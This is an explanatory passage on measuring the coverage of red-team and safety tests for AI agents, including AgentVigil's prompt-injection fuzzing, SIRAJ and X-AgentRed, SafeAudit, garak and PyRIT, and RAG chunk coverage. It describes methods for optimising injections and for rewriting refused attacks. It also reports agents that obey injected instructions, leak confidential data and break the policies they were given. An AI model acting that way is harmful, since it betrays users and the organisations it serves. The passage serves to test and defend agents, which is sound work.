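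seed score = weighted sum of (share of tasks on which it succeeded) and (bonus for tasks on which all earlier seeds had failed)

Suppose one injection succeeds on six of ten tasks, but earlier seeds had already succeeded on all six. Another succeeds on only two tasks, and no earlier seed had succeeded on either. The second injection earns the bonus, so AgentVigil may prefer it despite its lower success rate.

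AgentVigil stores its injections in a tree that links each variant to the seed it came from. When it chooses what to vary next, it balances exploitation, which means returning to seeds with high scores, against exploration, which means trying seeds it has rarely used. It does this with a rule called UCB1, which in general form is:

priority = average score + c√(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of selections so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this seed, and c sets the weight of exploration. With c = 1 and 22 selections in total, a seed with an average score of 0.6 after 20 selections has a priority of about 0.99, and a seed with an average score of 0.4 after two selections has a priority of about 1.64. The fuzzer picks the second seed, whose exploration bonus shrinks with each selection.

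Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on 142 AgentDojo tasks with an agent based on o3-mini. The benchmark's handwritten injections succeeded on 38 percent of the tasks. AgentVigil's starting templates reached 63 percent, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71 percent. Of the 33-point gain, 25 points came from the better templates and 8 from the search. The search contributed more on VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents, where it raised the rate from 54 to 70 percent. Fuzzing progressed more slowly when the researchers replaced both the scoring rule and the tree search with random selection. Because they replaced the two together, the experiment does not show how much the coverage bonus helped.

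AgentVigil also pooled the five best injections and tried them on agents that used other models, counting a task as a success if any of the five worked. The success rate on the same 142 tasks was 71 percent for o3-mini, 22 percent for GPT-4o and 3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old models. The tests were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the agents. This kind of coverage depends on both how thorough the tests are and how weak the agent is. A low figure can mean poor tests or a robust agent, and the figure would be zero for an agent that resisted every attack.

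### SIRAJ: planned variety

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the variety of the tests before any attack succeeds. The system starts from a list of the agent's tools and a broad risk category, such as leaking private information. A language model writes six specific outcomes for the category, such as leaking a password, and then five test cases for each outcome. For each new case, the model receives the earlier cases for that outcome and must write one that uses a different sequence of tools or changes whether the agent's environment contains hostile content.

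The researchers tested 16 agents built from 123 tools, with four risk categories for each agent. This gave 16 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 1,920 test cases.

SIRAJ's main diversity measure is the number of unique tool sequences among the 30 cases for one agent and one category. SIRAJ averaged 28.4, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote 30 cases independently without first listing outcomes. Listing the outcomes first raised the average from 15.6 to 18.3, so most of the improvement came from showing the model its earlier cases.

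Agent-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark, averaged 5.8 unique sequences, but it had only 429 cases in this comparison. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 cases, its average fell from 28.4 to 6.6. Nearly all of the original gap between SIRAJ and Agent-SafetyBench therefore reflects the number of tests, so a count of unique items means little without the number of tests.

The study also reports a 2.5-fold gain in the number of distinct risk outcomes. This gain cannot come from the main set-up, which asks for six outcomes per category, because the 30 independently written cases already contained 6.68 on average. SIRAJ exceeds that average when the tester asks for more outcomes (the researchers tried up to 15), so the measure partly reflects the tester's choice of setting.

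SIRAJ counts the tool sequences that test cases are predicted to produce, which may differ from what the agent does. In successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, the agent carried out the whole predicted sequence 63.5 percent of the time and usually made most of the predicted calls in the other cases. The predictions are therefore a fair guide to variety, but they are weaker evidence than a trace of the agent's actual calls.

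SIRAJ then uses the trace of each failed attempt to rewrite the cases that the agent refuses, for up to three rounds. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting. It succeeded on 49.7 percent of the cases that GPT-5-mini had refused, compared with 25.9 percent for the same model before training and 45.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The trained model's success rate on GPT-5 was 54.3 percent.

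The rate for GPT-5-mini was 74.7 percent across all cases, including those the agent never refused. Together, the two figures imply that about half of the test cases caused unsafe behaviour before any rewriting. When an agent is this easy to mislead, a varied set of plain requests exposes many failures. The agents ran at the lowest reasoning setting, which may have made them easier to mislead.

### X-AgentRed: paths across services

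X-AgentRed also chooses its tool sequences before it runs a test, but it takes them from a graph. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, argue that a language model left to choose for itself tends to pick familiar combinations of tools. They built a simulated environment with 30 services, including Gmail, Jira and Stripe, and 914 tools. X-AgentRed works as follows:

1. A language model reads each tool's description and lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes, and what harm it could contribute to.
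2. The model links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share one. The resulting graph has 29,367 links, about 3.5 percent of all possible ordered pairs.
3. X-AgentRed picks a tool that could cause a chosen type of harm and walks backwards along the links at random to get a path.
4. The model writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which following the path could cause the harm.
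5. After the run, X-AgentRed varies paths that caused harm by swapping some of their tools, and repairs paths that got stuck.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathers the customer's details from several services and posts them to a Slack channel that an outside collections company can read. Each step looks reasonable, and the leak appears only at the end of a 12-step path.

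ChainFuzzer also works backwards from dangerous operations, but it checks the code, whereas X-AgentRed needs only the descriptions.

Jung and colleagues define coverage as the share of the 914 tools that the agent called at least once. They compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods in which a language model chooses the tools. STAC joins individually harmless calls into a harmful chain, and TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four models. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed. The table gives percentages.

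| Agent's model | X-AgentRed, harmful | X-AgentRed, coverage | STAC, harmful | STAC, coverage | TRACE, harmful | TRACE, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 47.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 37.4 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6 | 37.1 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 19.4 |

X-AgentRed covered the most tools and found the most harmful scenarios on all four models. On each model, TRACE covered more tools than STAC but found fewer harmful scenarios, so ranking these two methods by tool coverage would put the less effective one first.

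The paper reports that X-AgentRed's harmful rate is 10.36 times TRACE's. This figure is the average of four ratios, one of which is 19 because TRACE succeeded only once on Claude Opus 4.8. In total, X-AgentRed succeeded in 192 scenarios and TRACE in 27, a ratio of about seven. For STAC, which succeeded in 105, the two methods give similar results, 1.77 from averaging the ratios and 1.83 from the totals.

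X-AgentRed may lead in coverage largely because its runs are longer. They averaged 23.2 tool calls, compared with 7.8 for STAC and 3.3 for TRACE, and an agent that makes more calls has more chances to use a new tool. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate diversity from path length. They also ran each configuration only once.

X-AgentRed is meant to test combinations of services, but the coverage figure counts tools one at a time. A set of tests could call all 914 tools without using Stripe and Slack in the same run. X-AgentRed's runs used 5.0 services on average, compared with 2.7 for STAC and 1.9 for TRACE. There are 142,506 ways to choose five services from 30, so 250 scenarios can reach only a tiny share of them.

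### Categories as a checklist

X-AgentRed also triggered all ten types of harm on its list, which include economic harm, data loss and unauthorised access. This is checklist coverage, the share of categories in which at least one test succeeded. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write it as:

C = (1/k) Σⱼ I(highest score in category j > τⱼ)

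Here k is the number of categories, τⱼ is the score above which a test in category j counts as a success, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The six categories include data exfiltration, inappropriate tool use and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The test target was a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rather than a complete agent.

A manager who has never seen a tool-call trace can understand a checklist result such as "five of six risk types", and the tester doesn't need access to the code. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, built with different software, on the same seven risk areas. They needed only a basic description of each system. Tool coverage would not have allowed a direct comparison, because the two agents have different tools.

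A checklist can also reveal gaps in coverage that can't be seen from the total number of vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues' full system found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. When they removed the rule that made it spread its search across categories, it still found 44, but in only two categories.

Once a method reaches every category, however, the score stops distinguishing good tests from better ones. Wei and colleagues gave five methods the same budget:

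| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Categories triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Wei and colleagues' system | 47 | 6 of 6 |

The last three methods all score 100 percent, although one found more than twice as many vulnerabilities as either of the others. The templates reach 100 percent only because of a single finding in the sixth category.

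A single reported success can also be a mistake by the judge. Kumar and colleagues ran 120 scenarios in each risk area. If an agent behaved safely in all 120 but the judge wrongly reported a successful attack 2 percent of the time, the area would still have about a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) of being counted as triggered. Running more scenarios raises that chance unless someone checks the reported successes by hand. In the X-AgentRed study, the harmful rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.6 percent when both judges had to agree and 50.0 percent when either was enough.

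The tester also sets the boundaries between categories. If tests trigger five of six categories, coverage is 83 percent, but merging the sixth with one of the others raises it to 100 percent without any new tests.

Average success rates also depend on which categories a test includes. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, tested eight models with five types of prompt injection, and two of the types succeeded no more than 2 percent of the time on any model. If the other three succeeded 60 percent of the time, the equally weighted average of all five would be about 36 percent. A tester who left out the two weak types would report 60 percent for the same agent.

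A category can also count as covered if the tests tried it, whether or not any attack succeeded. Kumar and colleagues' tests covered all seven areas in this sense before the agents produced any replies. By this definition, tests of a robust agent can reach full coverage and find no failures, which is impossible if only successful attacks count. A report should therefore give both the number of tests and the number of failures in each category.

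### What garak and PyRIT report

The widely used open-source scanner garak sends a model prompts from modules called probes, and its detectors flag the replies that count as failures, or "hits". According to PyPI, each probe has tags from several published lists of risks. The user chooses which list to group the results by, so one scan can produce different category tables.

garak's *Reporting* page describes the output. The report arranges results by category, then by probe, then by detector. Each result has a pass rate and a comparison with other models, and garak converts both into grades from 1 to 5. When it combines grades, it takes the lowest, so that good results cannot cancel out a serious failure. The attack success rates come with confidence intervals if there are at least 30 samples.

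The page also defines hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit. For a prompt with n replies, h of them hits, the standard estimator is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − h, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. Suppose five prompts each receive five replies, and one reply to each prompt is a hit. The ordinary success rate is 20 percent and hit@5 is 100 percent. Both are correct, but hit@5 needs only one hit per prompt, just as a checklist item needs only one success.

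For some probes, the report includes a grid of attack techniques and intents, with the number of evaluations in each cell. If the model never gave a usable reply, the cell shows 0 out of 0, so readers won't mistake it for a pass. None of these figures measures what share of an agent's tools, call sequences or data flows the probes reached.

According to garak's *FAQ*, comparing scores from different probes is meaningless. Scores also depend on the detector. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, one keyword detector passed all 20 replies in a set, while another flagged three of them.

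The framework can also reduce a scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on this number instead of the full report a security risk. The number is comparable only between scans that use the same version of the framework and the same settings, and an unchanged model's score will probably get worse as new versions of the framework appear.

Microsoft's PyRIT runs sets of attacks called scenarios. The *PyRIT Scanner* page lists families of them, such as jailbreaks, leakage and scams. Microsoft's related *AI Red Teaming Agent* produces a scorecard organized by attack technique and risk category.

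PyRIT can also report how reliable its judge is, which few of the studies above do in detail. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes judges that flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful replies that included polite disclaimers. Microsoft's team therefore had people label several hundred examples across many types of harm. If a judge with the same model, instructions and settings has already been tested against these labels, PyRIT prints its accuracy beside the attack results.

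Some of this information can be lost when results move to another program. DefectDojo, a platform for tracking security findings, imports PyRIT's successful and undetermined attacks but not those the target refused. If an agent refused all 50 attacks in a category, that category would be missing from the imported findings, as if nobody had tested it.

PyRIT also has limited ability to track an agent's state and analyse its behaviour over long tasks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*.

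### Different tests, one weakness

Testers often add a diversity measure to show that their tests are not copies of one another. A common choice is cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers representing two texts and is close to 1 if the lists point in nearly the same direction. Kumar and colleagues required the average similarity within each risk area to be below 0.7.

The average similarity can stay below that limit even when many scenarios are duplicates. Suppose the 120 scenarios in an area form ten groups of 12 identical scenarios, and any two from different groups have a similarity of 0.5. Only 660 of the 7,140 possible pairs are duplicates, so the average similarity is about 0.55. The set passes, although it contains only ten different scenarios. Reporting each scenario's similarity to its nearest neighbour would reveal the duplicates.

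Very different texts may exploit the same weakness. Suppose a recipe page, a hotel confirmation and a calendar note all contain the instruction about penguins. If the agent obeys all three, it has one weakness, to indirect prompt injection. The tests would still score well for textual diversity, and they could also count as covering three tools and three services.

X-AgentRed deliberately creates this kind of variety. It takes a path that caused harm, keeps the steps responsible and replaces the nonessential tools. In one example, it changed the tool that looks up a meeting note but kept the steps that find and unlock a vehicle. These variants caused harm 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for randomly sampled paths. The variants show that a weakness appears in more than one setting, but each one also adds a new path to the total.

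The 192 harmful scenarios contained 190 different planned paths, counted separately for each model. For GLM-5.2, all 79 successes had different paths, but those paths ended in only 19 different tools. Neither 79 nor 19 is necessarily the number of faults, because one tool can fail for several reasons and one fault can affect several tools. Jung and colleagues say their measures describe structural diversity rather than distinct causes. To count causes, a tester could treat two failures as the same if one rule would prevent both, which is close to how SafeAudit judges whether a failure is new.

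## SafeAudit: measuring what safety benchmarks leave untested

A public safety benchmark can reveal only the failures that its own test cases provoke, so an agent may still be unsafe after a developer fixes those failures and its score improves. SafeAudit, released in March 2026, tries to measure the unsafe patterns of tool calls that an agent could still follow after it passes a benchmark.

Most users in SafeAudit's test cases make ordinary requests rather than attacks, but the requests are ambiguous, rely on out-of-date information or put the agent under pressure. For example, a user asks the agent to send the quarterly accounts to "the billing head", and a contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor with that title. If the agent takes the first result without asking, it may send confidential accounts to the contractor.

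In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models tasks with a hidden risk. Even when the user meant no harm, the agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 percent of tasks, depending on the model.

### From tool workflows to test cases

SafeAudit generates its cases in two steps:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and writes 25 patterns of failure. Each has a user's goal, a chain of three to five tool calls, and a point where one call returns ambiguous, misleading or stale information that a later call treats as reliable.
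2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases, with a user's message and the data that the tools will return. This gives 500 cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.

In the first step, the researchers also tell the model to discard patterns that a simple safety rule would block, which affects how to interpret the results.

### From a benchmark to a list of rules

The researchers then need a way to decide which of the 500 cases the benchmark already deals with. They do this by turning the benchmark into a short list of safety rules:

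1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule that should prevent the failure. A case in which the agent emailed the wrong John might produce a rule that it must ask which John the user means.
2. The researchers add each rule separately to the agent's standing instructions and run the benchmark cases again. They keep the rule that makes the largest number of cases safe.
3. They set those cases aside and repeat the search on the rest, until they run out of cases or rules.

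With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this produced between 7 and 20 rules per environment, including 12 for email.

SafeAudit then applies the rules to the generated cases, one after another. After adding a rule, it reruns every case that is still unsafe, and a language model acting as judge labels each run. A case leaves the pool as soon as the judge labels it safe. The cases that remain after the last rule are "rule-resistant", and their share is the uncovered rate:

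uncovered rate = (generated cases still judged unsafe after every rule) / (all generated cases)

For GPT-4o-mini in the email environment, the rate was 56.4 percent, or 282 of 500 cases. The judge passed the other 218 at some point. Each pattern supplied 20 cases, so the 282 unsafe cases came from between 15 and 25 patterns and are not all separate weaknesses.

### Results on three benchmarks

SafeAudit uses four environments from each of three benchmarks. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 cases in which agents mostly face everyday tasks. In *AgentHarm* (2024), malicious users ask agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. ToolSafety contains recorded conversations in which agents use real web services.

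The researchers compared SafeAudit with two other ways of generating 500 cases. DirectGen prompts a model to list possible failures from the tool descriptions, and an adapted version of SIRAJ starts from risk categories. The table gives the average uncovered rate over the twelve environments, in percent.

| Agent's model | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8 | 30.0 | 45.4 |
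| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.2 | 19.4 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, and SIRAJ had the highest in the other five.

The researchers also tested five stronger models in five Agent-SafetyBench environments:

| Agent's model | Lowest uncovered rate (%) | Highest uncovered rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
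| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.8 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8 | 46.4 |

The developers use the uncovered rate to measure how incomplete a benchmark is, but the rate also depends on the agent. In the travel environment, it was 8.0 percent with GPT-5 and 46.4 percent with Qwen3-32B for the same benchmark.

### When a failure counts as new

An uncovered case may still resemble something in the benchmark, so the researchers checked separately for novelty. A language model labels every case with three things:

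- **Mechanism:** how the fault enters. The five options are ambiguity, stale information, missing information, use of the wrong item and too much trust in unchecked input.
- **Position:** where in the run it happens. The four options are fetching data, matching it to a tool's arguments, choosing an action and checking the result.
- **Scenario:** the kind of detail that separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role or a date.

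A case is new if no benchmark case has the same mechanism and position. If one does, a model compares the scenarios and classifies the case as new only if a safety rule for one scenario would not transfer to the other.

This is a better way to count weaknesses than comparing wording or tool sequences. For example, the three texts with the penguin instruction would probably count as one failure, since one rule could prevent all three. But the count depends on how broad a rule may be, because "check the recipient's job title" prevents only one kind of mistake, while "confirm anything uncertain with the user" might prevent dozens.

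In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered cases were new by this test, and its share of new cases was the highest of the three methods in nine of the twelve. Its biggest lead was in AgentHarm's drugs environment, where about 85 percent of its cases were new, compared with about 65 percent for each of the other two methods. That environment has only 20 benchmark cases, which are variants of five scenarios, so a generated case can easily differ from all of them. The test compares each generated case only with the benchmark, so many variants of one new pattern can all count as new.

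### The denominator is the generator's output

The 56.4 percent figure depends on the generator that wrote the 500 cases, so it is not the share of all unsafe email behaviour that Agent-SafetyBench misses. With the same model and environment, the rate was 31.8 percent for DirectGen's cases and 40.0 percent for SIRAJ's.

The instruction to discard easily blocked patterns also raises the rate. Suppose a generator drafts 500 cases and the rules fail to block 100 of them, a rate of 20 percent. If the generator discards 250 of the easily blocked cases, the rate rises to 40 percent, although neither the agent nor the benchmark has changed. DirectGen had no such instruction, so some of SafeAudit's lead over it may come from this selection rather than its use of tool workflows. The selection is sensible for someone who only wants to find gaps, because it avoids using agent runs on failures that are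 easy to prevent.

The developers do not claim absolute completeness, because the space of possible unsafe interactions is unbounded. Instead, they propose tracking how the uncovered rate changes as they add cases. For one environment from Agent-SafetyBench and one from AgentHarm, they generated 1,000 cases and calculated the rate for the first 10, the first 20 and so on up to 100. It rose and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that generating more cases reaches more of the unsafe behaviour, with diminishing returns.

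The curve is weak evidence for that. Adding cases can't reduce the number of uncovered cases, but their share will rise only if later cases are harder than earlier ones, or by chance. Chance matters because each of the first ten cases accounts for ten percentage points of the rate over those ten.

The plateau also doesn't prove that the generator has run out of new failures. If every second case resists the rules, the share stays at 50 percent even if each of those cases shows a different kind of failure. A count of distinct failures, or a statistical estimate of unseen behaviour, would be more useful for judging when to stop.

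The researchers also varied the number of patterns from 20 to 35, and the email rate stayed between 50.8 and 58.0 percent. The result is therefore not sensitive to that setting, but all the patterns came from the same kind of generator.

### Judges that err, and repeated chances to pass

The judge is a small model based on Qwen2.5-7B that Zhang and colleagues trained for their benchmark. It agreed with human labels on 91.5 percent of 200 runs by Gemini 1.5 Flash. SafeAudit uses it on other agents and on deliberately subtle cases, where it may be less accurate.

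To check whether the results depended on this judge, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using the instructions from OpenAgentSafety. The table gives uncovered rates in percent, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Environment | DirectGen, Qwen judge | SafeAudit, Qwen judge | DirectGen, GPT-4.1 judge | SafeAudit, GPT-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 31.8 | 56.4 | 33.6 | 45.8 |
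| Banking | 20.6 | 37.8 | 27.4 | 43.6 |
| Travel | 28.6 | 51.8 | 31.2 | 52.6 |
| Home assistant | 32.6 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 55.4 |

SafeAudit stays ahead in all four environments, so the ranking of the two methods seems robust. The size of its lead seems less robust, since it averages about 24 percentage points with the first judge and 16 with the second.

The two judges could agree and still both be wrong. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared each with human labels on 100 runs by GPT-4o. The Qwen judge disagreed with the humans on 26.1 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 on 39.1 percent. The humans labelled 71.7 percent of the runs unsafe, while the Qwen judge labelled more of them unsafe (81.5 percent) and GPT-4.1 far fewer (35.9 percent). The Qwen judge has no label for a run that breaks down before it reaches any danger, which helps explain its higher figure.

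In SafeAudit, random errors tend to lower the uncovered rate, because a single "safe" label permanently removes a case. Suppose an agent fails a case every time, but the judge wrongly passes 5 percent of runs. Over 12 rules, the case has only a 54 percent chance of staying in the pool (0.95¹²). The same is true if the judge is perfect and the agent behaves safely by luck in one run out of twenty. An environment with more rules gives each case more chances to drop out, regardless of the rules' content. Errors that repeat, such as a judge always misreading the same kind of run, could raise the rate.

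Another of the researchers' checks shows signs of this randomness. When they applied the rules in several random orders, the uncovered rate varied with a standard deviation of 5.2 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the environment. In their pseudocode, each run uses the original instructions plus a single rule. If the experiments followed it, the order cannot change which cases survive, so the variation must come from the agent or the judge. Order could matter if the rules instead accumulate in the agent's instructions. Either way, some of the smaller differences between methods are within this range, including SafeAudit's 5.4-point lead over SIRAJ with GPT-4o-mini in travel.

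### Cases that look covered but may not be

A generated case can leave the pool for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, since the agent might have handled it safely without any rules. The results tables don't give the unsafe rate before the rules were added, so a low rate afterward is hard to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate after the rules were added averaged about 60 percent in the environments from Agent-SafetyBench and ToolSafety but 16 percent in those from AgentHarm. AgentHarm may be more complete, or agents may be more cautious from the start when their tools look suited to crime.

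A weak agent can also seem safe because it never reaches the dangerous step. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average uncovered rate in the main experiment, although it scored worse than GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on Agent-SafetyBench. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B ranked as the safest model on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

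SafeAudit also tested whether the rules stopped agents from working. It gave three models 100 harmless tasks, with and without the full list of rules, and the average success rate fell by 5 percentage points with the rules. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each failed one more task out of 25 in each environment. SafeAudit concludes that the uncovered rates reflect gaps in the benchmarks and not indiscriminate refusal. Refusals are unlikely to have produced high rates, since an agent that refuses everything would normally look safe. The test is more useful for interpreting low rates, because it suggests that the rules did not make agents look safe by stopping them from doing anything.

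### Missing rules and ignored rules

Concluding that the benchmark has a gap because the agent still acts unsafely assumes that the agent follows a relevant rule when it has one. If the benchmark contains the right rule but the agent ignores it, the case still counts as uncovered.

Agents often ignore rules. When Zhang and colleagues added a list of their benchmark's ten failure types to the agents' instructions, weaker models did not improve, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 59.4 percent but stayed below 70 percent. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists four other benchmarks in which safety prompts cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models broke rules they found in their working environment, mostly after reading a rule and writing it down. They broke the same rules less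 often when the user stated them.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The agent's instructions already contained the company's policy, and they added four checks in ordinary code to block forbidden booking changes before they happened. The checks blocked at least one change in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini, SafeAudit's main test model, and in 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2. Some of these blocks were mistakes, since one check was right only 5 percent of the time, but the check on cancellations was right all 161 times it fired. If an agent had persistently broken the cancellation rule, SafeAudit would have counted that as evidence of a missing rule.

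This may explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. SafeAudit's developers attribute GPT-5's low rates to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply the benchmark's rules to new cases. They also acknowledge that they tested enforcing rules only by putting them in the agent's instructions, and they suggest trying external checks like those of Reddy and colleagues.

Reporting how many of the benchmark's own cases stay unsafe under the rules written for them would be one way to separate the two explanations. A suitable rule should exist for each of those cases, so a failure would suggest that the agent ignored the rule or that the rule was badly worded. If 10 percent of the benchmark's cases stayed unsafe, an uncovered rate of 12 percent on new cases would be weak evidence of gaps, while a rate of 56 percent would be much stronger evidence.

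An agent may also break a rule that it has been given and would otherwise follow, because it lacks the facts that show the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder also contains a confidential planning document, which the personnel department has left there temporarily under the name "Team Reference Sheet". A rule against sharing restricted documents would not be enough to stop the agent from sharing it, because nothing the agent can see marks it as restricted. In 60 cases where the deciding fact was hidden like this, each of five recent models broke the organisation's policy between 54 and 59 times.

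## Chunk Coverage: how much of a document collection the tests retrieve

An agent can apply a rule only if the facts that trigger it reach the model. When those facts are in a large document collection, the retriever determines which chunks of text the model receives. It ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are to the question's embedding, and passes the top k to the model. If k is 3, the model doesn't receive the fourth-ranked chunk, even if that chunk contains the answer.

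Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, proposed measuring a set of tests by the chunks it retrieves:

Chunk Coverage = (distinct chunks that at least one test retrieved) / (all chunks in the collection)

In the paper's example, a user asks by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The top three chunks give the revenue for 2023 ($8 million), the revenue for 2024 ($10 million), and the location of the company's headquarters (Zurich). The system correctly answers 25 percent. Two of the three chunks are relevant and fully support the answer, so the usual scores for a single question look good. But if the collection has 100 chunks and every test retrieves these same three, Chunk Coverage is 3 percent.

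Chunk coverage is computed from a record of what the retriever returned, without an oracle, so it can't distinguish a good retrieval from a bad one. For example, a retrieved chunk that says a company is based in Zurich counts as covered even if no test asked where the company is based.

### Writing questions for unretrieved chunks

Kim and colleagues also use coverage as a feedback signal, in a loop that writes new tests:

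1. Run each question and record the chunks that the retriever returns.
2. Calculate coverage, and stop if it has reached the target or the budget has run out.
3. List the chunks that no question has retrieved.
4. Have a language model read each of these chunks and write one or more questions that should retrieve it.
5. Add the new questions to the tests and repeat.

The model can read the target chunk before it writes the question, whereas AFL depends on chance mutations to reach new code. The question may still fail to retrieve the chunk, because other chunks may match the question better.

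### Attainable coverage

The study used five datasets, with k set to 3. One of them, MIMIC-IV, contains records of hospital patients with abdominal conditions such as appendicitis. It came without questions, so GPT-4o-mini wrote them using the loop. The other four contain financial reports and filings and came with questions, so the researchers only put those questions into different orders.

Attainable coverage is the coverage reached by asking every question in the pool. The researchers compared three ways of ordering each pool. Coverage-guided ordering favours questions that retrieve new chunks, overlap-biased ordering favours questions that retrieve the same chunks again, and the third ordering is random. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to reach half of attainable coverage.

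| Dataset | Chunks | Questions | Attainable coverage (%) | Tests, coverage-guided | Tests, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 2,160 | 1,709 | 25.4 | 248 | 530 |
| ConvFinQA | 13,444 | 3,454 | 13.3 | 871 | 1,226 |
| FinQA | 16,940 | 6,251 | 16.9 | 1,406 | 2,115 |
| TAT-DQA | 16,552 | 9,059 | 24.0 | 1,948 | 2,925 |
| VQAonBD | 5,722 | 9,813 | 38.3 | 1,080 | 2,096 |

On average, the coverage-guided order reached the halfway point 1.7 times as fast as random selection and 4.2 times as fast as the overlap-biased order. The comparison with random selection is more useful because no tester would deliberately choose redundant questions, as the overlap-biased order does.

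Half of attainable coverage ranges from 6.6 percent of all chunks in ConvFinQA to 19.2 percent in VQAonBD. Even the full question pools left most chunks unretrieved. VQAonBD's 9,813 questions retrieved three chunks each, for a total of 29,439 retrievals, but these included only about 2,190 different chunks, each retrieved about 13 times on average.

Kim and colleagues explain that the financial questions cover every page, but each page contains several chunks. A second reason may be that questions written about one page often retrieved chunks from others. The paper's failure counts show that in the four financial datasets, the top three chunks included nothing from the correct page for 51 to 73 percent of questions.

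This also shows why it matters whether coverage counts the text a question came from or the text it retrieved. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi et al., 2026) counts the sections from which a model wrote questions. By a similar count, the financial questions would cover 100 percent of pages. RAG-TESTER found 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs, compared with 20,293 for a simpler version, but it also added difficult passages and unanswerable questions, so we don't know how much coverage contributed.

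The MIMIC-IV result is more surprising. The budget allowed one attempt per chunk and the model could read the chunk first, but its questions retrieved only about 550 of the 2,160 chunks. One possible cause is hubness, in which a few chunks sit near the centre of the embedding space and are therefore fairly close to every question. *HypRAG* (2026) measured this on 100,000 passages, retrieving the top ten for each of 6,980 queries. With one embedding method, 97.45 percent of the passages were never retrieved. Even if no results had overlapped, the queries could have retrieved at most 69.8 percent of the passages.

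A chunk may therefore be missing from the results because no tester asked a question that needed it or because the retriever can hardly find it. More tests help only in the first case. In the second, users who need the chunk won't get it either, so the gap is a fault in the system. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that the positions of the embeddings help predict which material will be hard to retrieve, which suggests that testers could identify some of these chunks in advance.

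The speed figures also have limits. To choose the question that adds the most new chunks, a tester must first know what each remaining question retrieves. Retrieval takes little compute, so the method mainly saves the model calls that write and judge the answers. On MIMIC-IV, coverage also stalled after about 500 tests and rose again after about 1,600. If each step had chosen the question that added the most new chunks, the gain per test could never have increased, so the selection probably didn't always choose that question.

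All three orders used the same MIMIC-IV questions, which the loop had already written. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether writing questions for unretrieved chunks works better than writing them another way.

### How early the tests find faults

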